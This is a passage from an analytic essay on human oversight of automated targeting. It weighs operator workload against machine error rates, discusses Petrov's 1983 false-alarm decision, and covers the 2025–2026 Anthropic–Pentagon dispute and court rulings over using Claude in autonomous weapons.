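The claim about unreliable machines doesn't account for the number of cases. Software that proposes ten targets a day and gets two wrong is fairly unreliable, but an analyst who spends half an hour on each proposal can check them all in only five hours. People become overloaded when errors arrive faster than they can check them, as happened in the earlier air-defence example, where new tracks appeared every ten seconds.

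The experiments on steady automation and rare targets give the claim about reliable machines better support. People in those experiments missed more errors, but they still caught some. The dilemma is therefore most serious for a fast system whose operator does the same task more slowly, as in many military systems.

A force could avoid some of the problem by dividing the work as described earlier, with the software identifying vehicles and the operator judging the danger to people nearby. Suppose the software proposes 200 vehicles a week and misidentifies one in 1,000. An operator who only rechecks identifications will see one error every five weeks on average, and will probably miss it. But if one vehicle in five has people near it, an operator who judges the danger to them will have 40 difficult cases a week, which is enough to keep the operator attentive.

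Under this arrangement, nobody rechecks the software's identifications, so a force can accept it only with good evidence that the software rarely gets them wrong in that area. Reliability then frees the operator to judge whether the danger to bystanders is acceptable, which is better than using it to justify removing the operator. The arrangement needs more time than a missile attack allows. It could also weaken over time. If engineers later add software that estimates the danger to bystanders, the operator will be back to checking a machine. An army could also turn the judgement into a formality by setting a standard number of acceptable deaths, as Israeli officers said theirs did in Gaza.

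### Petrov's decision in 1983

The best-known example of a person overruling a warning system is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. Keating recounts that in 1983 a computerised system reported an American missile launch, and Petrov chose not to alert his superiors because he believed, correctly, that the alarm was false. Petrov later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, whereas he expected a real first strike to be enormous. He used knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start, which the system did not take into account.

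Petrov's decision is a good example of independent judgement but weak evidence of how well people judge in general. An officer who would correctly judge only one such alarm in 20 could still have been right that night, and a platoon leader who is right 95 per cent of the time will sometimes be wrong, as Ramos was. We also know about both men because of how their decisions turned out. Had the missiles been real, Petrov's silence would have deprived Soviet leaders of time they needed. And he was deciding whether to report an attack, not whether to launch a weapon, so others could still have prevented a war if he had passed the warning on.

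### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about whether AI was reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, and about who should decide that. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon was using Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but in autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

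In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. He also said the weapons needed proper oversight and guardrails, which did not yet exist.

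Shortly before Amodei's statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the military did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, Newsday reports. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, made the military argument on a podcast, using the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Michael considered an autonomous counterattack low-risk because it would happen in space, against something that was attacking. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

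Amodei and Michael could both be right about the weapons they had in mind. In Michael's examples, the surroundings make reliability much less important, because an interceptor that misses in space is unlikely to hit a bystander. His examples provide little evidence about a drone choosing between people in a town. The base is also a harder case than it sounds if friendly aircraft use it.

Michael says Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He refused because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Approving particular uses fits the evidence better, since a test record applies only to conditions like those of the test, but that doesn't mean a company should grant the approval. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier cannot expect to become part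 of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a fair point about democratic authority, because an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for its wars.

The government could set equally strict limits itself, most obviously in its directive on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement. If so, "all lawful uses" would allow much more than it did before, because the requirement was a policy, and uses that broke it could still be lawful. Parnell's statement that the military did not want such weapons described its intentions at the time, which it could change.

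On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The district court in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a different law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

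The judges were ruling on the government's powers and the company's rights, not on whether Claude could safely control a weapon. But at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas remarked that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had argued against using AI in autonomous weapons because it is unpredictable, but Katsas treated that unpredictability as a reason for the Pentagon to be wary of Anthropic's product.

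An objection based on what AI can do today may not last long. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, within six weeks of Amodei's statement. A model can get much better at finding software flaws, the purpose for which Anthropic offered Mythos, without getting better at telling combatants from civilians. But if later models did improve at that, Anthropic would have to lift its restriction or rely on its other reasons for it. In his statement, Amodei gives no error rate that would be low enough. He does say that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops, and a lower error rate alone might not provide that judgement.

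Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) interprets Anthropic's position as more ethical and legal than technical. An interview broadcast by WBUR (2026) gives this interpretation some support. In it, Amodei raised a separate worry about large armies of drones with no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot. Better reliability would not remove this worry and could make it worse, because a perfectly reliable drone would carry out an order to fire on a crowd that human soldiers could refuse.
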